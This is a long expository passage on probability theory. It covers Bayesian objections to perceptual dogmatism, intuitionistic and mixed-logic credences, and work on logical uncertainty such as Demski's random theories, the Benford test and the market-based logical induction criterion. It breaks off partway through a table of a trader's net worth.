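The probability that the table is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability that it is not a white table in red light falls from 0.833 to 0.75. Looking has ruled out a white table in white light, and that hypothesis's probability is divided among the other three in proportion to their prior probabilities. A red table remains three times as likely as a white table in red light, because the table was equally likely to look red in either case.

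### From lower probability to missing justification

Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. McBride points out that learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades but leaves the probability that it is an ace unchanged. The fall in the probability of "not M" therefore contradicts dogmatism only if two further principles are assumed. Under the first, closure, a person who has justification for believing p and can tell that p entails q also has justification for believing q. The second connects justification with probability. As Smith (2017) states it in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, if learning E gives a person justification for believing H, then P(H given E) is not lower than P(H).

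The objection starts from the assumption that the appearance justifies her in believing p. By closure, she then has justification for believing "not M". Learning A lowered the probability of "not M", so by Smith's principle she did not get this justification from A and must have had it already. Dogmatists say she did not need to have it already in order for the appearance to justify her in believing p.

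Smith's principle is weaker than the usual Bayesian account of evidence, which Jehle and Weatherson use. On that account, E is evidence for H only if it raises the probability of H. Smith requires only that E not lower the probability of H, but the dogmatist in the examples above does not meet even this requirement.

Miller sets out a version of the argument that relies on a limit to how confident the person can become. Since p entails "not M", her credence in p after learning A cannot be higher than her credence in "not M" after learning A, which cannot be higher than her credence in "not M" before she looked. To be 90% confident that the wall is red after looking, she must already have been at least 90% confident that it would not look red while being some other colour. Her trust in appearances therefore seems to have come before her confidence that the wall is red.

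Nico Silins has suggested a way to accept this limit and remain a dogmatist. Experience might justify p only if one also has justification for "not M", even though that justification is not what makes the belief in p justified. The justification for p could then still be immediate. Miller agrees that this is consistent but finds it implausible that people need prior justification for dismissing every sceptical hypothesis before they can learn anything by looking. Wright proposes that people have an entitlement to assume that some of these hypotheses are false, which is a rational warrant that does not depend on evidence. This would supply the prior justification that White asks for, but it abandons the dogmatist's claim that none is needed.

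### Replies that keep classical logic

#### Kung on having no reason

Peter Kung, in *On Having No Reason* (2010), questions the link between reasons and changes in probability. In his example, a newcomer to a card game has no idea how likely the various outcomes are, so she gives them equal credences. She then learns the rules and discovers that the outcomes are equally likely. Her credences have not changed, but she now has a reason for them. Kung argues that if a person can gain a reason without any rise in credence, she might also gain one while her credence falls. In the perceptual case, a person's credence of 0.95 in "not M" may not rest on any reason before she looks. Afterwards her credence is 0.90, but she has a reason to believe "not M".

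The card game shows that a credence does not indicate how much evidence supports it, but it is less clear that the example helps the dogmatist. The newcomer's equal credences naturally express ignorance, but a credence of 0.95 does not. Someone who knew nothing about her eyesight and gave equal credences to the four combinations of A and p would start with 0.75 in "not M", and learning A would leave her with only 0.5 in p. To end up confident of p, she must start out confident of "not M", and Kung needs that initial confidence to be reasonable although she has no reason for it.

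Smith also thinks his bridging principle has exceptions. He holds that some evidence makes a claim probable without justifying belief in it. Someone could exchange such evidence for evidence that makes the claim less probable but does justify belief. But he does not see this pattern in the perceptual cases, and he doubts that rejecting the principle will help dogmatists much.

#### Weatherson on learning what supports what

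In *The Bayesian and the Dogmatist* (2007), Weatherson accepted that dogmatism does not fit the usual Bayesian model and proposed changing the model. He represented a person's opinion by a set of classical probability functions instead of a single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, statisticians and psychologists also use models that depart from a single precise probability. Weatherson's model is unusual in that evidence can lead a person to discard some of the functions in her set as well as conditionalise the others. She can thus learn from experience that one thing is evidence for another.

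For example, suppose that her set contains two functions. Both give A a probability of 0.5, but one gives M a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.45, so her credence in "not M" ranges from 0.55 to 0.95. Conditionalising on A lowers these two values to 0.10 and 0.90. But if the experience also leads her to discard the function on which appearances are a poor guide, only 0.90 remains. Her lowest value for "not M" then rises from 0.55 to 0.90, even though conditionalising lowered the probability that each function gives "not M".

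The reply depends on discarding the less trusting function. Both functions gave A the same probability, so A does not favour either in the ordinary Bayesian way. A dogmatist can say that a rational person just comes to see that A supports p when she has the experience. White would probably regard that as the claim in dispute, but it is consistent, so the mathematics alone does not refute it.

#### Miller on what experience teaches

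Miller keeps classical probability but disputes the assumption that the person should conditionalise on A. According to the dogmatist, when a wall looks red to someone, the experience directly justifies two beliefs, one about how the wall looks and one about its colour. The objection's model includes only the first. Jehle and Weatherson acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption about conditionalising on A is controversial, but accept it for the sake of argument.

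Miller prefers a more flexible rule due to Richard Jeffrey, which applies when an experience changes a credence without making it 1. If a person's credence in E changes to some new value, her new credence in H should be

P_new(H) = P(H given E) × P_new(E) + P(H given not E) × P_new(not E).

Applying this rule to A alone does not remove the problem. With the earlier numbers, if her credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her credence in "not M" still falls from 0.95 to 0.90 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.91. But suppose the experience makes her certain of A and also directly raises her credence in p to 0.98. Her credence in M must then be the remaining 0.02, so her credence in "not M" rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

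The rule does not determine the figure of 0.98. Miller answers that Bayesian rules describe how a change in one credence should affect others, and that a theory of perception is needed to specify which credences an experience should change directly. This division is reasonable, but it leaves the theory of perception with much to explain. A person who already suspects that a red lamp is lighting the wall should not become 98% confident that the wall is red, so the direct effect of the experience on p has to depend on what she believes about the lighting.

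### Jehle and Weatherson's three-state model

Jehle and Weatherson accept that she conditionalises on A alone, but replace classical logic with intuitionistic logic. The third step of the classical proof then fails, because credences in M and "not M" may add up to less than 1, so learning A can raise both.

Their Kripke model has three states of information. Inquiry begins in state 1 and may move to state 2 or state 3. x can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

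| State | Supports A | Supports p | Supports M | Supports "not M" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | 1 − x |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | x |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | 0 |

State 1 does not support "not M" because inquiry could still reach state 3, where M holds. Only state 2 supports "not M", so the probability of "not M" is x. When the person learns A, she removes state 1. State 3 has no weight, so all the weight moves to state 2, and her credence in "not M" rises from x to 1. The smaller x is, the bigger the rise. The same happens to "if A then p" and "not A or p". These are equivalent to "not M" in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, so Jehle and Weatherson check each separately.

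The model shows that the classical proof depends on classical logic, but it is a rather strange picture of someone learning from experience. Before she looks, her credence in M is 0 and her credence in p given A is 1, so she is prepared to trust the appearance completely. Yet her credence in "not M" can be as close to 0 as one likes, because state 3 remains possible even though she gives it no weight.

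### Mixing two logics

Few dogmatists are intuitionists, and Jehle and Weatherson do not ask them to convert. They begin with someone who is undecided between two scientific theories. She has an opinion about how likely things are if the first is true, and another if the second is true. Her overall credence in any claim is the average of the two, weighted by her credence in each theory. Jehle and Weatherson treat theories about logic in the same way. If her credence in classical logic is c, and the rest of her credence goes to intuitionistic logic, then for any sentence S

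P(S) = c × P_classical(S) + (1 − c) × P_intuitionistic(S).

Averaging a classical probability function with an intuitionistic one always gives an intuitionistic probability function, because classical probability functions are also intuitionistic ones and averaging preserves Weatherson's axioms. For instance, if both functions give B at least as high a probability as A, so does their average. Jehle and Weatherson infer that a person with any doubt about whether classical or intuitionistic logic is correct should have intuitionistic credences. Those credences must also fit her confidence in each logic, so if she is 95% confident of classical logic, her credence in "p or not p" must be at least 0.95.

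Suppose, for example, that her credence in classical logic is 0.95. Conditional on classical logic being correct, she gives A a probability of 0.5 and M a probability of 0.001. Conditional on intuitionistic logic being correct, her probabilities follow the three-state model with x = 0.1.

| Claim | If classical logic is correct | If intuitionistic logic is correct | Overall credence |
|---|---|---|---|
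| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| M | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00095 |
| not M | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.95405 |
| A and not M | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.47905 |
| A or not A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.955 |

Her credence in "not M" is about 0.954 before she looks and 0.47905/0.48, or about 0.998, after she learns A. The appearance has raised her credence even though she is nearly certain that classical logic is correct.

Jehle and Weatherson state a theorem that such credences exist for every credence in classical logic strictly between 0 and 1. The example in their appendix doesn't prove it, because an inequality near the end is reversed. With their figures, an agent with equal credence in the two logics drops from 0.6875 to 0.5 in its credence in "not M". The theorem is still true, because examples like the one in the table exist for any credence in classical logic below 1, provided that M is improbable enough.

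This proviso matters because learning A affects her credence in "not M" in two ways. It makes M more probable, which lowers that credence, and it removes state 1, which raises it. With a 5% doubt about classical logic, the second effect is larger only if M is already quite improbable. If M had a classical probability of 0.05, as in the first illustration of the objection, and everything else in the example were unchanged, her credence in "not M" would start at 0.9075 and fall to about 0.901. A person with a much smaller doubt would need M to be even more improbable. Jehle and Weatherson are right that even a tiny doubt about logic can be enough, but only against sceptical hypotheses to which the person already gives a tiny probability.

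On the assumption that classical logic is correct, her credence in "not M" still falls, from 0.999 to 0.998, which the averages don't show. A was also more probable on this assumption than on the intuitionistic one, so if she treats the two logics exactly like rival scientific theories, as the method suggests, the appearance of a red wall raises her credence in classical logic from 0.95 to about 0.99. Setting x to 0.5 avoids this odd result by making A equally probable on either assumption. Her credence in "not M" then still rises, from about 0.974 to 0.998.

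### Smith's three results

Smith agrees that the classical proof fails in intuitionistic probability theory but does not think that this rescues dogmatism. He argues that someone who takes intuitionistic logic seriously may doubt that "either I'm wearing socks or I'm not" is true purely because of its form, without doubting that it is true. In the same way, she may doubt that logic alone requires A to lower the probability of "not M" and still have every reason to think that it does so in this case. Smith supports this with three theorems about the credences she would need to avoid the conclusion.

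Smith's own model has the same structure as Jehle and Weatherson's but gives each of the three states a weight of 1/3, so M and "not M" both start at 1/3. Learning A removes state 1, and both rise to 1/2. Smith thinks of the weight on state 1 as a reservoir that belongs to neither M nor "not M". Classical probability has no such reservoir, so anything M gains must come from "not M".

The three results hold for every intuitionistic probability function in which M has nonzero probability, A is not certain, and learning A does not lower the probability of "not M". M can be any claim that entails A. In Smith's main example, A is "it appears to me that I have a mole on my left thigh", and M is the claim that he is a brain in a vat being supplied with that appearance.

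*She must doubt "M or not M".* M and "not M" exclude each other, so her credences in them add up to her credence in "M or not M". If that credence were 1, it would stay 1 after she learned A. Learning A raises her credence in M, so it would have to lower her credence in "not M".

She must regard A as evidence for "M or not M", because learning A raises her credence in M and does not lower her credence in "not M", so the sum of the two rises.

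*She must doubt "A or not A".* Suppose instead that she is certain of it, so that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. "Not M" follows both from "A and not M" and from "not A", and these exclude each other. Her credence in "not M" must therefore be at least

P(not M given A) × P(A) + 1 × P(not A).

This is a weighted average of P(not M given A) and 1. Since M has some probability given A, P(not M given A) is below 1, so the average is higher than P(not M given A). Learning A therefore lowers her credence in "not M", which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

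The next table applies these results to the three examples. Jehle and Weatherson's model gives M a probability of 0, a case Smith's proofs exclude, but the three consequences also hold in that model.

| Example | "not M" before and after A | "M or not M" before and after A | "A or not A" before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehle and Weatherson, x = 0.1 | 0.1, then 1 | 0.1, then 1 | 0.1 |
| Smith, equal weights | 1/3, then 1/2 | 2/3, then 1 | 2/3 |
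| Mixture with 0.95 in classical logic | 0.954, then 0.998 | 0.955, then 1 | 0.955 |

In the mixture, a person who is 95% sure of classical logic has a credence of only 0.955 in "either it appears to me that p or it does not". All of her doubt comes from the 5% credence she gives to intuitionistic logic. That credence creates doubt here only if she also thinks that this instance of excluded middle may fail if intuitionistic logic is correct. An intuitionist can still be certain of excluded middle for claims that anyone can easily check.

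### Could the dogmatist accept the doubts?

Smith considers two grounds for doubting such instances. One is the view, associated with Michael Dummett, that excluded middle may fail for claims that nobody could ever verify. The hypothesis that someone is a brain in a vat might be such a claim, although Smith thinks one can imagine evidence for and against it. But the Bayesian objection works just as well with an ordinary sceptical hypothesis that he could easily verify, such as that he has a fake plastic mole glued to his thigh and no real one. The view gives even less reason to doubt "A or not A", because few things are easier for a person to check than how something looks to her now. It also does not explain why the appearance of a mole should be evidence that there is a fact of the matter about whether he is a brain in a vat.

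The other ground is vagueness. Some marks are borderline moles, and an appearance can be borderline too. A few theories of vagueness let excluded middle fail in such cases, but dogmatists want their view to cover clear cases as well. They would also need to find borderline cases in many different appearances, such as the appearance that one is sitting down or that there is no vat nearby.

A third answer, which Smith does not discuss, is to interpret the weights as probabilities of where inquiry will stop, as Weatherson did in his thesis. A credence of 0.1 in "A or not A" would then mean that the person will probably never establish whether it appears to her that p, perhaps because she never looks. She need not suspect that there is no fact of the matter, and looking at the wall would be expected to raise the credence. But a classical Bayesian can reply, as before, that the person's chance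 of establishing "not M" is not her credence in it, and the original proof still applies to that credence.

Smith's third proof also limits how much the dogmatist can gain. If d is a person's doubt about "A or not A" (1 minus her credence in it), the same steps show that learning A can raise her credence in "not M" by at most d. In the mixture, d is 0.045 and the rise is about 0.044. Since classical logic guarantees "A or not A", d cannot exceed her doubt about classical logic. Someone who is 95% sure of classical logic and ends up 90% confident that the wall is red must have been at least 85% confident of "not M" before she looked. This is Miller's limit with a small allowance for doubt about logic. An appearance can raise a very low credence in "not M" to a high one only if the person has very serious doubts about excluded middle.

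Jehle and Weatherson could fairly answer that they set out to refute one particular argument, which claimed that A never raises credence in "not M". They found coherent credences for which this is false. Smith's results do not contradict them, but show that these credences are unreasonable for nearly every appearance that dogmatists care about. The argument therefore still works if one adds the premise that there is a fact about how things look to the person. No published reply seems to defend the doubts Smith describes.

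Smith thinks that dogmatism conflicts with something people find obvious before they have done any probability theory, though he does not conclude that the classical axioms are beyond question. He imagines being seriously afraid that he is a brain in a vat, in a simulated world where he appears to have a mole on his thigh. If he rolls up his trousers and sees a mole, he will hardly be relieved. Smith argues that any good theory of evidence should fit this reaction, so a theory that let the appearance count against his fear would be less credible for doing so. This applies to Weatherson's sets of functions and to Miller's use of Jeffrey's rule as much as to intuitionistic probability. Dogmatists who adopt one of those models still have to explain why the anxious man is wrong not to be reassured, or why his case differs from that of someone who has no such fear.

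Mixing logics does not help with unproved mathematics either. Classical and intuitionistic probability both require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to give the digit claim D a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging the two credences therefore also gives 1 or 0, however she divides her credence between the two logics.

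## Probability distributions over complete theories

Changing the logic does not allow for doubt about the digit claim D. Another line of research, which goes back to the 1950s, keeps classical logic and studies what credences a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. Researchers then looked for algorithms whose credences approach those limiting credences, and for ways to make the algorithms' credences reasonable in the meantime.

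### Coherence as a mixture of complete theories

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, neither prove nor refute some sentences. A complete theory contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. One can extend the axioms to many different complete, consistent theories by making different choices about the undecided sentences.

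Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent credences correspond exactly to probability distributions over these complete extensions (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Inductive Coherence*, 2016). Suppose that the axioms leave G and H undecided but prove that G implies H. Each extension then contains both sentences, only H, or neither. If these three groups have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the credence in G is 0.2 and the credence in H is 0.7. H cannot be less probable than G, because every extension that contains G also contains H.

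All the extensions agree about D, so a coherent agent who is certain of the axioms can choose only her credences in undecided sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues regard coherent credences as the final opinions of someone who has proved everything provable.

No program can calculate such credences. If one could do so to any desired accuracy, it could build a complete, consistent extension of the axioms. It would go through all sentences in order and add each one or its negation, choosing whichever it first found to have positive probability together with its earlier choices. But J. Barkley Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list such an extension. A program can at best approximate coherent credences, by producing for each sentence a sequence of numbers that converges to the right value.

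### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, defines a distribution of this kind by building theories at random:

1. Draw a random sentence from a grammar that chooses each symbol with a fixed probability. Every extra symbol makes a sentence less likely, so short sentences come up more often.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and otherwise discard it.
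3. Repeat forever.

The credence in A is the probability that A is eventually among the kept sentences.

In a much simpler case, suppose the grammar can produce only p, with probability 1/2, and q and "not both p and q", each with probability 1/4. Any two of these sentences are consistent but all three are not, so the process keeps the first two it draws. The chance that p comes last is 1/6 and the chance that q comes last is 5/12, so the credence is 5/6 in p and 7/12 in q.

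Demski uses Weatherson's four axioms, applied to classical logic, to show that the credences are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so the process will eventually draw and keep it, and its credence is 1. If A implies B, then once A is on the list the process will reject anything that rules out B, so B will eventually join the list. B is therefore at least as probable as A. For every sentence, either it or its negation eventually joins the list, so the theory is complete. Every consistent sentence has a credence above 0 because it might be the first one drawn.

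No program can carry out this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. A search will eventually find a contradiction if one exists, but failing to find one so far doesn't show that the list is consistent. Demski therefore approximates the credence in A in rounds. In round t, the program draws sentences until A or "not A" appears. After each draw, it spends time t looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of rounds that end with A converges to the credence in A. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later version by Sam Eisenstat that checks only whether the sentences are consistent under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always do with truth tables. With a suitable method of updating, this version still converges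 to coherent credences.

### Confidence in universal claims

One might want a reasoner's credence in Goldbach's conjecture to approach 1 as people verify it for more and more even numbers. Demski acknowledges that his distribution lacks this property.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms do not prove it. They still prove every individual case, so an agent who is certain of the axioms is already certain of each case and learns nothing from checking more. Some complete theories contain all these cases and also the negation of the conjecture. These theories are consistent because the axioms allow structures with additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and the counterexample may be one of those. Demski's distribution gives these theories some probability, so the credence in the conjecture stays below 1.

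*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter and colleagues, 2013) adds two conditions to coherence so that a distribution can learn universal claims from their instances. The Gaifman condition, or Gaifman inductivity, requires the credence in "everything has property F" to equal the limit of the credences in "the first n things have F" as n grows. The Cournot condition, much like Cromwell's law, requires a credence above 0 in sentences that could be true.

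Let U be a universal claim. Since U entails its instances,

P(U given the first n instances) = P(U) / P(the first n instances).

The denominator falls towards P(U) as n grows because of the Gaifman condition, so the ratio approaches 1 if P(U) is above 0. Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution can confirm every universal claim of a suitable kind exactly when it meets both conditions. They also prove that such distributions exist.

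Hutter and colleagues' strong version of the Cournot condition requires a credence above 0 in every sentence that is true in some model. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they do not refute the sentence "these axioms are inconsistent". That sentence is therefore true in some model, so the strong version requires a credence above 0 in it. But for each number n, a calculation shows that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. Given the axioms, the Gaifman condition then requires certainty that no number encodes such a proof, which leaves a credence of 0 in inconsistency. Hutter and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker Cournot condition.

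Their distribution also has no computable approximation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues credit this result to Will Sawin and Demski. Given the axioms of arithmetic, calculation settles every sentence without the quantifiers "for every" or "there is". The Gaifman condition then extends the correct answers to sentences with any number of these quantifiers, so every true sentence of arithmetic has credence 1. If an algorithm's outputs converged to these credences, a formula of arithmetic describing that algorithm could define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

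### The incompatibility result of Sawin and Demski

Sawin and Demski also considered a more modest requirement, which concerns only the simplest universal claims, called Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, n passes this test", where a program can carry out the test for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m pass this test". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every n there is an m greater than n such that m and m + 2 are both prime.

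If an algorithm's credences converge to a coherent distribution that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, then that distribution gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence. The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) mentions "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short Π2 truths. A short proof using a self-referential sentence shows that the limit can be exactly 0.

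1. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence G that is equivalent to "the algorithm's credence in G converges to 0". Since the credences do converge, G amounts to the Π2 claim that for every k and N there is a stage after N at which the credence in G is below 1/k.
2. Suppose that G is false. Then for some k and N, the credence in G is at least 1/k at every stage after N.
3. The statement that this holds for that particular k and N is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting credence is 1.
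4. That statement entails "not G", so the limiting credence in "not G" is also 1, and the limiting credence in G is 0. This contradicts step 2.
5. G is therefore true, and its limiting credence is 0.

The agent ends up certain that a true sentence is false. Demski's distribution avoids this because it assigns probability below 1 to true but unprovable Π1 sentences. Hutter and colleagues' distribution avoids it because no algorithm can approximate that distribution. An algorithmic reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can either become certain of every true Π1 sentence or give every true Π2 sentence a probability above 0, but not both.

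### Credences held today

These results describe the limit of a reasoner's credences, but the question about D concerns her credence before she has finished a calculation. A program could give 0.99 to both D and "not D" until the day it computes the digit, and then give 1 to the true claim and 0 to the false one. Its credences in these sentences would be perfect in the limit, because changing finitely many terms of a sequence never changes its limit. Coherence in the limit is therefore compatible with any credence in D today. Even if the program must be certain, at stage n, of every theorem with a proof of at most n steps, it may still give D any credence until it reaches a proof of D or of "not D".

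Demski's distribution can also give odd probabilities before anyone has done the relevant calculation. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives an example in which we learn that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have a property Q. Some numbers in this range are easy to define but hard to compute, such as the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) times pi. A credence of 0.9 that this number has Q seems reasonable, but Demski's distribution gives about 0.5. This is probably because the process is about equally likely to draw "it has Q" or "it does not have Q" early, and both are consistent with the 90% figure. Jeremy Hahn, who lists conditions for a good distribution over mathematical sentences, reports that Hutter's proposal has the same fault.

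#### Distributions over normal forms

Distributions over consistent theories allow no uncertainty about D, but one can also assign probabilities to descriptions that may turn out to be impossible. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) uses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's method for rewriting any sentence of first-order logic in a normal form, which lists the mutually exclusive kinds of world that would make it true. Some of these kinds are contradictory, and no program can always identify them. Huang assigns probabilities to all the kinds, contradictory or not, in a way that allows a form of Bayesian updating.

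Two logically equivalent sentences may then have different probabilities, because their normal forms may contain different impossible worlds. Huang allows this because a method that always recognised equivalent sentences would need a theorem prover. The reasoner can doubt D by giving weight to an impossible case, as in Williams's doxastic probabilism, but the representation does not determine how much. Huang suggests that a program might learn the weights by playing a game against itself about which descriptions are consistent.

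The number of descriptions makes this impractical. Suppose the only relation in the language is "less than", and consider sentences with two nested quantifiers. An individual may or may not be less than itself. A second individual can relate to it in eight ways, and for each of these, such an individual may or may not exist. That makes 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of individual. Each kind may or may not exist in a given world, so there are 2⁵¹² kinds of world, which is more than 10¹⁵⁴. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) develops a geometric version that represents sentences as vectors, but the number of dimensions grows just as fast.

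### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) studied algorithms that must give a credence within a time limit. Their test case uses a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3. The first two are 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and later ones are far larger. A program could in principle calculate any of them, but they doubt that anyone will ever know even the first digit of the third.

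According to Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3, about 30.1% of which begin with 1. Nobody has proved it for the much sparser sequence used in the Benford test, but without a better method of prediction, 0.301 seems the only reasonable credence that a number in that sequence begins with 1. An algorithm passes the test if its credence in "the nth number begins with 1" converges to log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103, as n grows.

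A programmer could pass this test by writing the answer into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise it to any sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Roughly, this means that no quick program can select a subsequence in which the frequency of true sentences stays away from p. If the program is k bits long, the frequency among the first m sentences it selects must differ from p by less than

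c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole pattern. Longer programs have more leeway because there are more of them, and some will select unusual subsequences by luck. The bound comes from a theorem about random fluctuations, and a real coin would satisfy it with probability 1 for some c.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm searches for a reference class, which is a set of similar sentences that a short program can pick out. It then calculates how often the sentences it has settled in that class are true. It also checks other short programs that select part of the class, where the frequency might be different. The algorithm chooses the probability with the smallest worst-case mismatch across these selections. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p.

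If the parities of pi's digits form an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2, the algorithm's credence in "the nth digit is odd" approaches 0.5 as n grows. Mathematicians have not even proved that half of pi's digits are odd, so this application depends on a conjecture. The theorem also doesn't determine the credence for the 87,653rd digit, since an algorithm could assign 0.99 to each of the first million claims and still approach 0.5 as n grows. But unlike coherence in the limit, the theorem applies to credences that the algorithm must produce within a time limit.

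### Inductive coherence

The Benford algorithm learns frequencies, but Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test and also converge to coherent credences. *Inductive Coherence* starts from the logical relations between sentences instead. It calls a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can output the nth one in a time polynomial in n, meaning a time bounded by some fixed power of n. An algorithm is inductively coherent if its credences at stage n meet three conditions:

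- The credence in a contradiction converges to 0.
- In any quickly computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next, the credence at stage n in the nth sentence converges.
- If three quickly computable sequences provably have exactly one true sentence at each position n, the sum of the credences at stage n in the three nth sentences converges to 1.

These conditions can force a reasoner to recognise a pattern long before it could find the proofs. For example, suppose a program quickly lists infinitely many theorems, but the length of the shortest proof of the nth theorem grows faster than any exponential function of n. If this sequence is combined with two sequences of contradictions, exactly one of the three sentences at each position is true, so the credences sum to 1 in the limit. The two contradictions contribute nothing to that limit, so the credence in the nth theorem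 converges to 1. Inductively coherent credences also converge to a coherent distribution, because a program can quickly repeat any single sentence forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues meet these conditions by changing Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program outputs a list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list. A short program can output an infinite list of theorems, so the process is likely to accept that list early and then assigns credence to every theorem on it. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that, for the same reason, the modified process can give positive probability to the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic taken together.

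Inductive coherence requires the credences for the ten possible values of the nth digit of pi to sum to 1 in the limit, but it does not require them to be equal. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, without further information, 10% is a reasonable credence that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, and that they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to give this answer. Like Hacking's and Garber's rules, inductive coherence would also allow a credence of 0.9 in "the nth digit is odd" for each remote digit not yet computed.

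MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that the institute's researchers could make an algorithm respect logical relations or learn frequencies, but had difficulty combining the two. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues achieved both by treating credences as prices in a market.

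## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a credence as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a reasoner's credence in Goldbach's conjecture is 0.75 on day 40, anyone may buy shares in the conjecture from her, or sell them to her, at 75 cents each that day. By their standard, she reasons well if no trader with limited computing time can keep making money from her forever while risking only a fixed sum.

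### Prices, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The spreadsheet shows only the credences she has written down so far, which separates what she believes from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but have to count to tell whether a sum of fourteen ones is. Each column lists the day's credences as prices, and the sequence of columns P₁, P₂, P₃, … is called a market. A program can compute the price Pₙ(A) of any sentence A on any day n.

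A deductive process supplies the theorems by releasing a finite list each day, and each list includes everything on the one before. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a public database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of a finite set of sentences, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The program's running time on day n must be polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

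The next table shows an order from a trader that knows some arithmetic and thinks the market is too sure of Goldbach's conjecture.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | −$0.98 |
| Total | | | $2.47 |

At the day's prices the trader has gained nothing, because its holdings are worth exactly what it paid for them. After the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It is then $1.53 ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 ahead if it is true.

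### What it means to exploit a market

We may never learn whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the trader's net worth has to be judged under different assignments of true or false to every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call each assignment a world. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem released by that day true.

Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. The truth tables treat any sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is" as a single unit, much as Garber did with the sentences in his physicist's calculator. A plausible world may therefore make "every number has property F" true and "7 has property F" false until the deductive process outputs a theorem that connects them. A program can always check plausibility for a finite set of sentences, as in Eisenstat's version of Demski's process.

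Let V(n, W) be a trader's net worth after day n in world W. This is its cash, plus a dollar for every share it holds in a sentence that is true in W, minus a dollar for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

- There is a fixed sum b such that V(n, W) is at least −b for every day n and every world W plausible on that day.
- For every sum m, however large, V(n, W) exceeds m for some day n and some world W plausible on that day.

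A trader exploits the market if the trader's plausible net worth is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor relative to the given deductive process.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 10, worlds in which it is false remain plausible until then, and in those worlds the trader has lost $4.50 after nine days. From day 10 on, the theorem is true in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

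A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither proves nor refutes A or B alone. The trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of the 20 shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both false (plausible only until "A or B" is released) | $0 | −$5 |
| Only A true | $10 | $5 |
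| Only B true | $10 | $5 |
| Both true | $20 | $15 |

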